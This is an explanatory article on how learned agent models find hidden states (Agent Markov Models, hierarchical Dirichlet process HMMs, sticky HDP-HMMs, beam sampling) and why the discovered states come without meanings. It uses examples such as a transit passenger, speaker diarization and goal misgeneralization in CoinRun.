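# Labelling the hidden states of learned agent models, and what domain experts add to Bayesian nonparametric state discovery

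## What is a latent state in a model of an agent, and what does it mean to label it?

Agent modelling means using a record of an agent's past behaviour to work out how it chooses what to do next. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or software, and the observer who builds the model may be a person or a program. The observer usually cannot record everything that drives the behaviour. For example, a factory robot's cameras show where a worker stands and which tool she picks up, but not which job she has in mind, whether she is tired, or how far she trusts the robot. A latent state is a variable in the model that represents something the observer cannot see but that affects how the agent acts.

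Learning algorithms can find such variables in recorded behaviour, but they return only a numbered list with a table of probabilities for each number. Labelling is the step where a person or a program describes what the agent is doing or why in each state, for example by turning "state 2" into "heading home". These labels often go well beyond what the probabilities support.

### Five stations and a hidden destination

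In a 2018 MIT technical report, *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making without Complete State Specification*, Unhelkar and Shah describe a passenger on a transit line with five stations in a row, A to E. At each station the passenger can take a train in either direction or wait. The observer sees the station and the choice but not where the passenger intends to go. The sequence of stations and choices is an execution trace.

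Suppose the passenger starts at E, rides left to A, then rides right, back to E. The trace is E left, D left, C left, B left, A right, B right, C right, D right. The passenger went left once and right once at each of B, C and D, so the best model based on the station alone is a coin toss at those three stations. The trace contains six of these coin tosses, so its probability under that model is 1 in 64. A passenger simulated with the model would also need sixteen moves on average to get from E to A, while the real one needs four. If the model also includes a hidden variable that has one value for each direction and flips at the ends of the line, the same trace has a probability of one, given the starting value.

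The standard tool for modelling hidden variables that change over time is the hidden Markov model (HMM). In an HMM, the hidden state changes at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and each state produces visible outputs with its own probabilities. A two-state HMM fitted to the passenger's moves would capture that left and right moves each come in runs. But nothing visible affects how the hidden state changes, so the model can assign a probability of roughly one in four to turning round at any step, but cannot place the turn at the terminus.

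The Agent Markov Model (AMM), which Unhelkar and Shah introduced in the 2018 report, removes that restriction. It has these parts:

- a set of known states s, which the observer can see (here, the station);
- a set of actions a (left, right, wait);
- a set of latent states x, which only the agent has access to (here, the intended destination);
- a policy π(a|s,x), the probability that the agent takes action a in known state s and latent state x;
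- a transition function Ts(s′|s,a), the probability that the known state becomes s′ after action a;
- a transition function Tx(x′|x,s,a), the probability that the latent state becomes x′, given the old latent state, the known state and the action;
- a starting distribution bx(x) over the latent states.

Given the starting station, the probability of a whole history, including its latent states, is bx(x₀) multiplied at every step by π(a|s,x), Ts(s′|s,a) and Tx(x′|x,s,a). The passenger always moves left in latent state 1 and right in latent state 2, so π(left|s,1) = 1 and π(right|s,2) = 1. The latent state changes only on arrival at a terminus. It switches from 1 to 2 after a left move from B, which ends at A, so Tx(2|1,B,left) = 1. It switches back after a right move from D, so Tx(1|2,D,right) = 1.

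Ts does not depend on the latent state x, so a latent state affects the visible world only through the actions it leads to. An intention to reach E, for example, does not move the agent along the line unless the agent acts on it. The AMM also does not assume that the agent is maximising a reward, or doing so well, which makes it suitable for modelling people. The observer knows Ts from the start and has to estimate everything that involves x, including the number of latent states. Unhelkar and Shah use a Bayesian nonparametric prior so that they do not have to fix that number in advance.

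Later work is often more specific about what x represents. In *IDIL*, an algorithm that learns to imitate human experts, Seo and Unhelkar (2024) treat x as the expert's intent, meaning a preferred way of doing the task, and assume that the set of possible intents is known and finite. The names of the states can then come from the list of intents, but if there is no such list before learning starts, they need another source.

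### Index, description and label

After learning, the observer of the passenger has a state index, the number 2, which is arbitrary and could be swapped with 1 throughout without changing anything. The observer also has a statistical description of state 2: the agent moves right from every station, and the state ends on arrival at E. More traces can confirm or correct that description. The observer does not yet have a label, a name in human language for what the agent is doing, and several labels would fit.

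| Label for state 2 | What it adds to the description | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| "moves right" | almost nothing | more traces from the same line |
| "heading for E" | E is the destination, and not merely where the track stops | extend the line beyond E |
| "wants to go home" | the agent goes to E because home is there | move the home, or ask the agent |

The weakest label is only shorthand for the description. Stronger labels imply predictions about situations that never occurred in the data, so traces from the ordinary line cannot test them. Unhelkar and Shah acknowledge one form of this problem in the 2018 report, where they note that their method merges two preferences into a single latent state if both lead to the same policy. Suppose a passenger rides to E on some days to go home and on others to see a dentist next door. On this line, the method assigns both kinds of trip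 to state 2. The label "going home" is then wrong for some of the trips, and the traces don't show which.

Even the description may not be unique. In Unhelkar and Shah's example, Alice travels between home at E and work at A, while Bob thinks of himself as inbound to or outbound from the city centre at C. When both ride from E to A, Alice keeps one intention the whole way and Bob's changes from inbound to outbound at C, but their traces are identical. Seo and Unhelkar note that, in general, several AMMs can produce the same visible behaviour.

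A well-known case of a strong label failing comes from the video game CoinRun, where the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An observer would probably have said that the agent wanted the coin. But when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. This behaviour fitted the weaker label "moves right" better than "wants the coin". It also fitted "moves towards the wall", and the researchers needed further experiments to favour "moves right" over that label. They also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents far more likely to go for it. On ordinary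 levels, agents trained with and without those random placements would look much alike, but "wants the coin" would be a suitable label only for those trained with them.

Psychologists test for the same gap in animals. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a goal, unlike a habit, combines with new knowledge about the world, so behaviour changes when the facts change. An experimenter trains a rat to find water in a maze and then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place, after only a little training, that counts as evidence of a goal. If it keeps going, the behaviour looks like habit. The equivalent for the passenger would be moving to a flat near C. A passenger who kept riding to E for a week after the move would be following a habit, at least in part. "Wants" is harder still to establish, because Abel and Ho also distinguish goals from desires,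 which may never affect behaviour.

An observer who can rearrange the world in this way is much better placed than one who can only watch, but interventions do not always give a clear answer. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, steer through a grid towards a goal square. In one version they placed a key on the grid with no door for it to open. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so "heading for the goal" is a fair label. It also picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. An observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether this reflects a second goal, a distraction or a habit left over from training. Failure is ambiguous too, because an agent that never reaches the goal may have the aim but lack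 the ability. Arghal and colleagues write that there is "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals" to such systems. They also decode the model's internal activations and find a rough map of the grid and traces of multi-step plans.

That method is unavailable when the agent is a human commuter, and it still involves the labelling problem when the agent is a program. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that behavioural measures depend on assumptions built into the definition of a goal, while probes of internal states depend on what those states mean. The second objection matters most here, because a researcher who finds an activation pattern and calls it "the plan to reach the goal" has labelled a latent state.

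### Two senses of grounding

A label needs a connection to something outside the model, and researchers call this connection grounding. The term covers two kinds of connection, and a state can have one without the other.

The older sense comes from *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, in which Harnad (1990) asked how symbols that a machine manipulates purely by their shape could mean anything to the machine itself. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary only ever finds more unknown characters. Whatever meaning people find in a program's symbols is, in Harnad's phrase, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad proposed that a system first learn to detect horses and stripes from sensor data, and that the names attach to those learned detectors. "Zebra" can then be described as a horse with stripes, and somebody who has never seen one could recognise it.

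By this standard, the passenger's state 2 is more grounded than it looks. Its probabilities link it to stations and moves, and if a camera reports the stations, the number is tied to perception and action. Harnad would still not call that meaning, because on his account a system that reliably answers "horse" to horses has only "an inert taxonomy" until it can combine its names into propositions. He also warns in the same paper that behaviour people can interpret as purposeful need not be purposeful.

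The label is also tied to a human vocabulary. A person who hears "heading home" draws on experience to form expectations, for instance that the passenger will leave the station at E and not come back until morning. The label is grounded in this sense when those expectations match what the agent does in that state. Sensors alone do not provide this grounding. The borrowed meaning that troubled Harnad does no harm here, because an observer that reports to people needs words that give them the right expectations, whether or not the words mean anything to the observer. Harnad says in a footnote that symbol grounding is a problem for cognitive modelling, not for artificial intelligence in general.

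In the 2018 report, Unhelkar and Shah tried to do without a shared vocabulary. Their observer can ask the agent only about visible things, with questions about whether the latent state can change when the agent takes a particular action in a particular position. They kept to this "common ground" because the agent's names for its states might differ from the observer's. This is sensible, but a human passenger would still have to decide what "latent state" refers to in their own case before answering, so some of the vocabulary problem remains.

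### Who needs the words, and the 2019 claim

A numbered state is often enough for prediction. A robot that infers that an agent is in state 2 can expect a move to the right and keep out of the way. Unhelkar's (2020) MIT doctoral thesis, *Effective Information Sharing for Human-Robot Collaboration*, presents the AMM partly as a way for a robot's developer to specify a model of a human teammate with less labelling effort. States need labels in words when a person has to read the model, correct it or act on it. For example, a tutoring program needs them to report on a student's reasoning to a teacher, and a robot needs them to explain its own decisions.

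*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent AI coach for teams. It fits an AMM to each team member, infers what each one intends during a task, and prompts the team to pause and reconsider when the intents do not match. State numbers alone would not help the team, so the researchers have a human annotator label the intents in part of the training data. They note that keeping a human in the loop during the task is impractical. They also remark that domain experts would struggle to write down such a model by hand, which requires specifying transition probabilities as well as knowing the task.

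The coach starts from a set of task-specific intents. In *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making with Partial Specification of Agent Behavior*, Unhelkar and Shah (2019) address the harder case, in which the learner must also discover the states. They want a model that matches the process behind the agent's behaviour, not just one that predicts it, and they let the observer supply partial knowledge of that behaviour as constraints on the learning. The method learns latent states but not their semantic labels. Unhelkar and Shah posit that making the states interpretable will require interaction with a domain expert, someone who knows the task or the kind of agent.

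They offer this as a supposition, not a result. Part of it follows from the set-up. A trace from the transit line contains five station letters and a few actions, and nothing about homes or jobs, so the word "home" has to come from outside the trace. It could come from an expert, but also from the passenger, a map of the houses around E, or a program trained on human text. Supplying it may not require interaction either, since an expert might provide a list of likely destinations just once. And an expert on commuters who is shown state 2 may well confidently label it "going home" when the traces support only "moves right".

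## How does a Bayesian nonparametric model discover states without being told how many there are?

The passenger on the transit line needs two latent states, one for each direction, but an observer who has only the traces does not know that. The usual approach is to fit an HMM with one state, then two, then three, and compare the results, which takes a lot of computing. A Bayesian nonparametric model needs only a single fit. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over models with any number of states that expresses what the observer considers plausible before seeing any data. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior, a distribution that favours models with as many states as are needed to explain the traces.

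A model with infinitely many states can be computed because a finite trace can visit only finitely many of them. The algorithm stores the visited states individually and keeps one number for the rest, their combined probability.

### Breaking a stick

The prior begins with a list of weights, β₁, β₂, β₃ and so on, one for each possible latent state. The weights add up to one, and each expresses how popular its state is overall. A procedure known as stick-breaking generates them. Take a stick of length one, break off a random share and call its length β₁. Then break a random share off what remains to get β₂, and continue in the same way. If the first three shares happen to be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the result is:

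| Break | Share of what remains | Weight of the new state | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The last 0.15 belongs to all further states together. Statisticians write β ~ GEM(γ) for weights generated like this, after Griffiths, Engen and McCloskey. The parameter γ controls the size of the shares, each of which comes from a Beta(1, γ) distribution with average 1/(1+γ). With γ = 1, the average share is a half, and on average an eighth of the stick is left after three breaks. With γ = 4, the average share is a fifth, and on average about half of the stick is left after three breaks. With a larger γ, the observer therefore expects more states to matter, without committing to a number.

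The same prior also makes states already in use more likely to be used again. Suppose the model assigns observations to states one at a time, without knowing the states' weights. After n assignments, the next observation opens a new state with probability γ/(n+γ), and it joins an existing state with probability proportional to the number of observations already in that state. With γ = 1, the chance of a new state is one in ten after nine assignments and one in a hundred after 99. The data have to favour an extra state strongly enough to outweigh this low probability, which keeps the number of states small. The chance never falls to zero, however, which affects how far the final count can be trusted.

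### One stick for every row

A transition table has one row for each current state, listing the probabilities of all possible next states, so a model with unlimited states has unlimited rows. Breaking a fresh stick for each row does not work, because nothing would make the states in one row the same as the states in another. Teh, Jordan and colleagues (2006), in *Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, explain that each state corresponds to a point drawn from a continuous distribution, and two independent sets of such points have no members in common. A passenger who turned round at A could enter a state for moving right, but the row for that state would not include the earlier state for moving left, so the model would need a new state for every leg of every journey.

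The solution is to break one stick into a shared list of state probabilities, β, and generate each row of the table as a random variation on β. Each row follows a Dirichlet process, DP(α, β), which is a distribution over lists of probabilities whose average is β. Since every row spreads its probability over the states in β, state 2 is the same state in every row, and the model can return to a state it has left.

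The parameter α controls how closely the rows resemble β. With the weights from the table above and α = 4, the probability of moving to state 1 has a mean of 0.5 in every row and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the rows differ considerably. With α = 99 the standard deviation is 0.05 and the rows are nearly identical, so knowing the current state barely helps to predict the next one. When α is very small, most of each row's probability falls on a single destination, which suits the passenger, whose next latent state is almost always certain.

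Data change a row through counts of the transitions out of its state. Suppose that, in the algorithm's current guess at the state sequence, the agent leaves one state four times, three times for state 2 and once for state 1. With α = 4, the prior counts as four more transitions, divided according to β. The expected probability of moving to state 2 is then (3 + 4 × 0.2)/(4 + 4) = 0.475, and for state 1 it is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/8 = 0.375. State 3 gets 0.075 because other rows use it, even though this row has no transitions to it. The remaining 0.075 is for states that have not appeared yet.

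Adding a distribution over visible outputs for each state gives the hierarchical Dirichlet process HMM (HDP-HMM). It grew out of the "infinite HMM" of Beal, Ghahramani and Rasmussen, and Teh and colleagues showed that the two models are equivalent. They trained theirs on the letters of 20 sentences from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and tested it on 40 others. It predicted the text better than ordinary HMMs with anything from 1 to 60 states, trained in three different ways. *Beam Sampling for the Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Van Gael, Saatci and colleagues, 2008) reports a similar test on 1,000 characters from the book. The model settled on around 16 states, which was also roughly the best number for the ordinary HMMs in the comparison. The experiment shows that one fit can replace a search over model sizes when the aim is prediction, but it isn't evidence that Lewis Carroll had 16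 states of mind.

### The infinite AMM

An HDP-HMM has no place for actions or for a known state such as the passenger's station. In the 2018 report, Unhelkar and Shah put the same prior on the AMM and call the result the infinite AMM, or iAMM. It has four ingredients:

- β ~ GEM(γ), the overall weights of the latent states;
- bx ~ DP(α, β), the starting distribution over latent states;
- Tx(·|x,s,a) ~ DP(α, β), a separate row for every combination of latent state, known state and action;
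- π(·|s,x) ~ Dirichlet(ρ), the prior on the policy.

Ts needs no prior, because the observer already knows it.

The separate rows let the model place the passenger's change of direction at the terminus. According to Unhelkar and Shah, earlier nonparametric methods for inferring an agent's rewards assumed that changes of latent state do not depend on the action or the known state, and so could miss this kind of rule. Separate rows also make the table much larger, since two latent states, five stations and three actions require 30 rows. In the eight-move trace from E to A and back, each pairing of station and action occurs only once, so no row records more than one transition. The passenger never waits, so the rows for waiting reflect only the prior and are not facts about the passenger.

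The policy prior also works by counting. In their experiments, Unhelkar and Shah set ρ to 0.1 for each action, which makes all actions equally likely before any data arrive but lets a single observation change the estimates sharply. With three actions, the expected probability of "left" begins at a third, and one observed left move raises it to (1 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.3), or about 0.85. With ρ = 1 it would rise only to 0.5. A low ρ therefore favours latent states in which the agent nearly always does the same thing at a given station, and makes the model more likely to split mixed behaviour between two states. The prior can also differ between known states, so an observer can include any advance knowledge of the policy.

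### Beam sampling

No formula gives the posterior of the infinite AMM directly. Unhelkar and Shah approximate it by sampling: the algorithm starts with a random assignment of latent states to the steps of the traces and then revises its guesses over and over. In each round it:

1. draws the starting distribution, the transition rows and the policies, given the current state sequence;
2. draws a random threshold for each step of each trace;
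3. draws a complete new state sequence, using only transitions whose probability exceeds the threshold;
4. draws β again and, if the researcher wants, α and γ.

After enough rounds, the guesses behave like draws from the posterior.

The thresholds make an infinite model manageable. Van Gael and colleagues devised them for the HDP-HMM and called the method beam sampling. Suppose a row gives states 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15, with 0.15 left over, and the current sequence moves to state 1 at this step. The threshold is a random number between 0 and 0.5. If it is 0.18, only states 1 and 2 are candidates for this step in the next sequence. If it is 0.1, state 3 is also a candidate, and the leftover 0.15 might contain another state above the threshold, so the algorithm continues breaking the stick. If the next piece is 0.12, state 4 becomes a candidate, with its own transition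 rows and policy. The remaining 0.03 is below the threshold, so it cannot contain another candidate and the algorithm stops breaking the stick.

With a finite set of candidates, the algorithm can use a standard two-pass method. It works forwards through the trace, calculating how probable each candidate is at each step given the agent's actions up to that point. Then it works backwards to draw the whole sequence of states. If state 4 explains some steps well, the new sequence may include it, and the model has gained a state. A state disappears when no steps are assigned to it any longer. In the long run the thresholds do not distort the result, because low ones come up often enough for every possible sequence to be drawn with the correct probability.

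Neighbouring steps usually share a state, so an algorithm that changes one step at a time can hardly ever move a long segment from one state to another. Drawing the whole sequence at once makes such moves easier. Van Gael and colleagues compared the two approaches on 4,050 measurements of rock layers from a borehole. After 10,000 rounds, beam sampling, which draws the whole sequence at once, had found structure in the data, but the step-by-step method had not.

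Unhelkar and Shah tested the infinite AMM on simulated passengers who each had two or three destinations to visit, all at A or E. They ran ten trials of ten traces each. In every trial they discarded the first 2,000 rounds and then kept every 400th until they had 20 candidate models. All ten trials correctly produced models with more than one latent state, but the transition tables and policies in the samples generally differed from those of the simulated agent. The method can also return a single state, which would mean that the known features are enough to explain the agent's choices.

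### Variational inference and the limit K

Unhelkar and Shah note that variational inference, the main alternative to sampling, could also fit the infinite AMM. It approximates the posterior by optimisation. The researcher chooses a family of simpler distributions, usually one that treats the state sequence and the transition rows as independent of each other, and the algorithm searches that family for the distribution closest to the posterior.

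This requires an upper limit K on the number of states. *The Segmented iHMM* (Saeedi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) describes such a limit in a related model. Any state sequence that uses an index above K gets a probability of zero, and each row of the transition matrix has one extra entry for everything beyond the limit. Because K is a ceiling rather than an estimate, a researcher who expects about five states might set it at 20 and let the prior leave most of them unused. If the fitted model uses all 20, the ceiling was probably too low. A very high ceiling makes fitting slow, because the computation for each pass through the data grows with the square of K, so moving from 20 to 40 roughly quadruples it.

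Samplers can also cap the number of states. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *A Sticky HDP-HMM with Application to Speaker Diarization*, preferred this approach to beam sampling, which they found slow when a good sequence contains several improbable transitions. Beam sampling can consider such a sequence only if the thresholds are low at all of those steps. The choice of method is mostly practical, but it can affect which states a researcher finds, because neither a slow sampler nor an approximate optimiser is certain to reach the best explanation in the time available.

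### Rapid switching and the sticky parameter

Fox and colleagues were working on speaker diarization, the task of dividing a meeting recording by speaker when the number of speakers is unknown. Each state of the HDP-HMM was meant to represent one speaker, but the model created redundant states and switched rapidly among them, splitting one person's speech across several states.

The fault comes from the shared β. Every row has the same average, so the prior does not distinguish between staying in a state and moving to a different one. If a state has weight 0.2, the average probability of staying in it is also 0.2, and a state with exactly that probability lasts 1.25 steps on average. Most goals, moods and turns of speech last much longer. Long traces can outweigh the prior, but often another explanation fits the data just as well. For example, a passenger might sometimes let a crowded train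 go, so that the trace alternates between moving right and waiting. One latent state with a mixed policy explains this, but so do two alternating states, one for moving and one for waiting. Once the algorithm adopts the two-state explanation, its transition counts make the alternation look more probable in the next round.

The problem is worse when the observations are categories rather than measurements. Nearby measurements tend to fall into the same state, but categories such as "right" and "wait" have no such closeness. Fox and colleagues showed this with artificial data that had 20 possible symbols and five true states, each with a 0.98 probability of continuing. After 30,000 rounds, the plain HDP-HMM still produced state sequences that switched far too fast. An agent's actions are usually categories, so this result is more relevant to agent models.

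Their correction is to add a sticky parameter, κ, to each state's own entry in its row. The expected probability of staying in state j becomes

(αβⱼ + κ)/(α + κ).

With α = 4, βⱼ = 0.2 and κ = 0, this is 0.2, as before. With κ = 6 it is (0.8 + 6)/10 = 0.68, and a state with that probability lasts about three steps on average. Setting κ = 6 has the same effect as adding six earlier transitions from the state to itself to the row's counts. The other entries shrink in proportion, so the probability of moving to a state with weight 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

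Fox and colleagues put a prior on the fraction κ/(α + κ), which is 0.6 in this example, and let the data adjust it instead of fixing κ by hand, so the sticky model can still learn fast changes. When they generated data from four states, each with only a 0.4 probability of continuing, the model inferred a low value for the fraction and recovered the states about as quickly as the plain version.

On recordings of 21 real meetings, the sticky model had an error rate of 17.84%, against 23.91% for the plain HDP-HMM and 18.37% for the best system in a 2007 competition on the same data. The sticky model needed a much longer run on one difficult meeting to reach that figure, and without that run its error rate was 19.01%. It clearly beats the plain model either way, but it beats the competition winner only with the longer run. Fox and colleagues also report that the plain model almost always gave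 the data a higher likelihood, even though it divided the meetings less accurately. Splitting a speaker into many narrow states fits the sound more closely, so a researcher who picks models by fit alone may well pick the wrong one. Finding out whether people understand stickier states more easily would require tests with people.

The infinite AMM of 2018 has no sticky parameter. Unhelkar and Shah expect latent states to change rarely, but they use that expectation only when choosing questions for the agent, not in the prior. Adding κ to the AMM would be simple and would reduce false switches everywhere, but it would also slow the discovery of the places where real switches happen. This is a drawback for agents like the passenger, who always changes goal in the same place. Suppose every transition recorded in the row for arriving at A in state 1 is a switch to state 2, which has weight 0.2.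 With α = 4 and no κ, three such switches bring the expected probability of switching to 0.54. With κ = 6, reaching the same probability takes ten.

### Related models

Several other models use the same construction. One is the infinite partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Doshi-Velez, Pfau and colleagues describe in *Bayesian Nonparametric Methods for Partially-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2012). It adds actions and rewards to the HDP-HMM so that a program can plan in a world it observes only in part. Its hidden states describe the program's surroundings, not another agent's mind. Doshi-Velez and colleagues want these states to support good predictions and decisions, whether or not they match any "true" state of the world.

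Panella and Gmytrasiewicz's *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs* is closer to the AMM. It models another agent as a finite-state controller, a simple machine whose current node determines how it acts, and learns the controller from the agent's behaviour. A stick-breaking prior leaves the number of nodes open, so the controller can grow with the complexity of the data.

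Other related models treat time differently. The semi-Markov version of the HDP-HMM gives every state its own distribution of durations, which is more flexible than a single κ. Hierarchical versions have states within states, for example "sitting down" with "bending the knees" inside it. The segmented model of Saeedi and colleagues is a simpler compromise, in which an ordinary infinite HMM occasionally jumps to a fresh state and marks the start of a new segment. They object that a sticky HDP-HMM treats the observations within a state as independent, whereas a person using drawing software, for example, has to select an object before moving it. The AMM partly avoids this problem because its policy also depends on the known state, which can include the fact that an object is already selected.

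### What comes out

At the end, the researcher has a collection of samples. Each contains a sequence of latent states for every trace, a starting distribution, a transition table and a policy for each state. Numbers identify all the states, and the numbering can change from one sample to the next. For the passenger's eight moves, three samples might look like this:

| Sample | State at each step | Disagreements with sample A, as numbered | Disagreements after the best renumbering |
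|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 | – | – |
| B | 3 3 3 3 1 1 1 1 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 1 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 | 1 | 1 |

A and B are the same solution with the states numbered differently, so their numbers disagree at every step. Averaging the samples is therefore meaningless, as is counting how often the passenger was "in state 1". Researchers can instead measure how often two moments share a state, because renumbering does not change the result. In the borehole data, Van Gael and colleagues found that the first and last segments belonged to the same state in about 90% of samples.

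When Fox and colleagues need a single sequence, they choose the sample that disagrees least, on average, with the others after the states are renumbered to match as closely as possible. They found this more reliable than choosing the sample with the highest likelihood, which tends to favour too many states. In the difficult meeting, however, two speakers sounded alike and many of the runs merged them, so the typical sequence was wrong while the most likely one was nearly right. Fox and colleagues calculated that picking the best of the five most likely samples for each meeting would reduce the overall error to 14.61%, but this requires knowing who was actually speaking, which is information the model does not have.

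### What a human has already decided

The researcher does not have to specify the number of states but must make many other choices, each of which affects which states the model finds.

| Choice | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| γ | how many states carry noticeable weight | Unhelkar and Shah used a weak prior, since they treated the number as unknown |
| α | how much the transition rows differ | Unhelkar and Shah chose a prior that favours rows with one main destination |
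| κ | how long states last | for the meetings, Fox and colleagues used a prior that puts the sticky fraction at about 0.99 on average |
| Observation model | what counts as one kind of behaviour | Fox and colleagues let each speaker's voice have several typical sounds |
| Time step | the scale on which changes are visible | Fox and colleagues averaged the sound over blocks of 250 milliseconds |

Learning γ, α and κ from the data makes the results less sensitive to the modeller's choices, but the modeller must still choose priors for these parameters.

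The observation model can matter more than parameters such as κ, which controls stickiness. When Fox and colleagues allowed each speaker only one bell-shaped distribution of sounds, the sticky model's error was 34.97%, about twice its error with the more flexible description. Removing κ from the restricted model raised the error by only about two percentage points. The researchers chose the 250-millisecond blocks partly to stop the model from finding changes within one person's speech, which are real but were not what they were looking for.

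In the AMM, the policy takes the place of the observation model, and the most important decision may be what to include in the known state. Suppose the passenger always rides left in the morning and right in the evening. If the observer records only stations, the model needs two latent states to explain the journeys. Recording the time of day as well reduces the correct number to one, because the known features then explain the journeys, even though the passenger's intentions are the same. The model discovers whatever affects the agent's choices and is missing from the observer's list of features. A person who knows commuters can therefore change the discovered states before the algorithm runs, by suggesting that the observer record the time.

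## Why do discovered states arrive without meanings?

Even with good features and a long sampler run, the researcher gets numbered states without names. This happens because the numbering is arbitrary, different models can produce the same traces, motives that lead to the same actions merge into one state, and the algorithm searches only for states that help prediction. A simple convention can fix the numbering, but when two models produce the same traces, collecting more traces of the same kind may never show which is right.

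### Renumbering and label switching

The likelihood is the probability of the observed traces under a model. In the AMM, the latent state x appears in the starting distribution, the policy and the transition function Tx. If a researcher swaps the state numbers 1 and 2 in all three, every trace keeps the same probability, because the likelihood is a sum over all possible sequences of latent states and the swap only reorders the terms.

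Renumbering a model's hidden states doesn't change how well the model fits the data. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to number three states, and 3,628,800 ways to number ten. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) point out that with r discrete hidden states, at least r! sets of parameters produce the same distribution of observations. More traces can't single out one numbering, because they change the likelihood of all the numberings equally. Nor can the data determine the states' names. Calling state 1 "heading home" and state 2 "heading to work" fits exactly as well as the reverse, because the likelihood calculation doesn't use names.

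With three states, the posterior therefore has six equally high peaks. A sampler that moves from one peak to another changes the numbering partway through its run, which statisticians call label switching. Averages over samples then become meaningless. If the passenger in state 1 goes left at C with probability 0.95 in half of the samples and 0.05 in the other half, the average is 0.5, the same coin toss that the latent states were supposed to replace. A sampler that never switches gives tidier averages, but it has explored only one peak and may be moving too little to find better explanations. Allman and colleagues note that relabelling does little harm when a researcher wants a single best-fitting model but can cause major problems in Bayesian work.

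One remedy is an ordering rule, such as giving number 1 to the state in which the agent goes left most often. This works only if the states differ clearly on the chosen feature. But renumbering is a minor obstacle to interpretation, because anyone who can read the policy table will see that the agent moves right in one of the states, whatever its number.

### Alice and Bob

A more serious problem is that different models can produce the same traces. In Unhelkar and Shah's example, Alice travels between home at E and work at A, while Bob is either inbound to the centre at C or outbound from it. The table follows both from E to A and extends the example to the return journey.

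| Station | Move | Alice's latent state | Bob's latent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | left | to A | inbound |
| D | left | to A | inbound |
| C | left | to A | outbound |
| B | left | to A | outbound |
| A | right | to E | inbound |
| B | right | to E | inbound |
| C | right | to E | outbound |
| D | right | to E | outbound |

The observer sees only the first two columns, which are the same for both passengers. Alice's latent state changes once, at A, while Bob's changes three times, at C, at A and at C again.

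If Bob has only two latent states, an observer could eventually tell the two models apart by watching more journeys. "Outbound" does not determine which way he leaves C, since both directions lead away from the centre. If each direction is equally likely, Bob's model gives this round trip a probability of one in four, while Alice's gives it a probability of one. After five round trips without a turn at C, the probability under Bob's model is 1 in 1,024, and the observer would have good reason to prefer Alice's.

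But suppose Bob has three latent states: inbound, outbound to A and outbound to E. The AMM allows the next latent state to depend on the last station and move, so arriving at C from D can lead to "outbound to A" and arriving from B can lead to "outbound to E". Both models then give every such journey a probability of one, given the starting state, so observing more trips can't distinguish them. The choice then depends on the prior, which usually favours fewer states, so an observer who watches Bob will probably learn Alice's model. That model will predict all of his moves but be wrong about his intentions, which could matter when something changes. If a fault closes the line between C and A, Alice has no reason to leave home, but Bob may still want to go to the centre.

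Unhelkar and Shah use the example to explain why their sampler's models differed from the true ones. They compared the pairs of known state and action at which the latent state can change in each model. On the transit line, the most likely model got 4.7 of these pairs wrong on average. This is a large error because a passenger who changes goal only at the two ends has just two such pairs, moving left from B and moving right from D. In a second simulation, where a robot helped a person carry a heavy part between two depots, the average error was 7.1 pairs. Asking the agent questions reduced both errors.

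The example proves that this kind of ambiguity is possible, but not that it caused all of these errors. Each trial had only ten traces, so many rows of the transition table had little or no data, and the sampler may also have missed better models. More data or a longer run could help with those problems, but not with telling Alice from the three-state Bob.

### Two motives, one policy

A learned model can also merge latent states, for example by having a single state for the passenger's trips home and trips to the dentist. Allman and colleagues analyze a simple model in which each observation belongs to one hidden class. If two classes produce the same distribution of observations, the data determine only their combined share of the observations. If trips home and trips to the dentist are two such classes, a passenger who goes home on 90% of these trips looks the same as one who goes home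 on half of them.

Unhelkar and Shah's statement that states with the same policy merge is a little too strong. Each latent state in the AMM also has its own transition probabilities, and these may differ between states with the same policy. Suppose the passenger waits at E until the latent state changes, which happens each hour with probability 0.5 after a trip to the dentist and 0.05 after a trip home. The average stays are then 2 hours and 20 hours. A single state with one hourly probability cannot reproduce that mixture of short and long stays, so with enough trips the data should favour two states.

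Even then, the observer can learn the motive only from the length of the stay at E, because the two trips look identical on the train. This is enough to label last month's journeys, but it comes too late to offer the passenger help on the way.

The carrying robot has a similar problem. Its latent states represent whether it is busy and whether it has correctly identified the person's request. A robot that ignores a request because it is busy may behave just like one that has misunderstood, so a model that merges the two states can predict that the robot will not come. But the person would want to know the reason, because it makes sense to wait if the robot is busy and to repeat the request if it has misunderstood.

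### States that serve prediction

The learning procedure does not favour states that correspond to anything in the agent's mind. Doshi-Velez and colleagues do not require the states of the infinite POMDP to match any true state. They regard these states as the information needed to make the system Markovian, which means that the current state contains everything in the past that is relevant to the future. A summary of the past therefore qualifies as a state if any two histories with the same summary have the same probabilities for what comes next.

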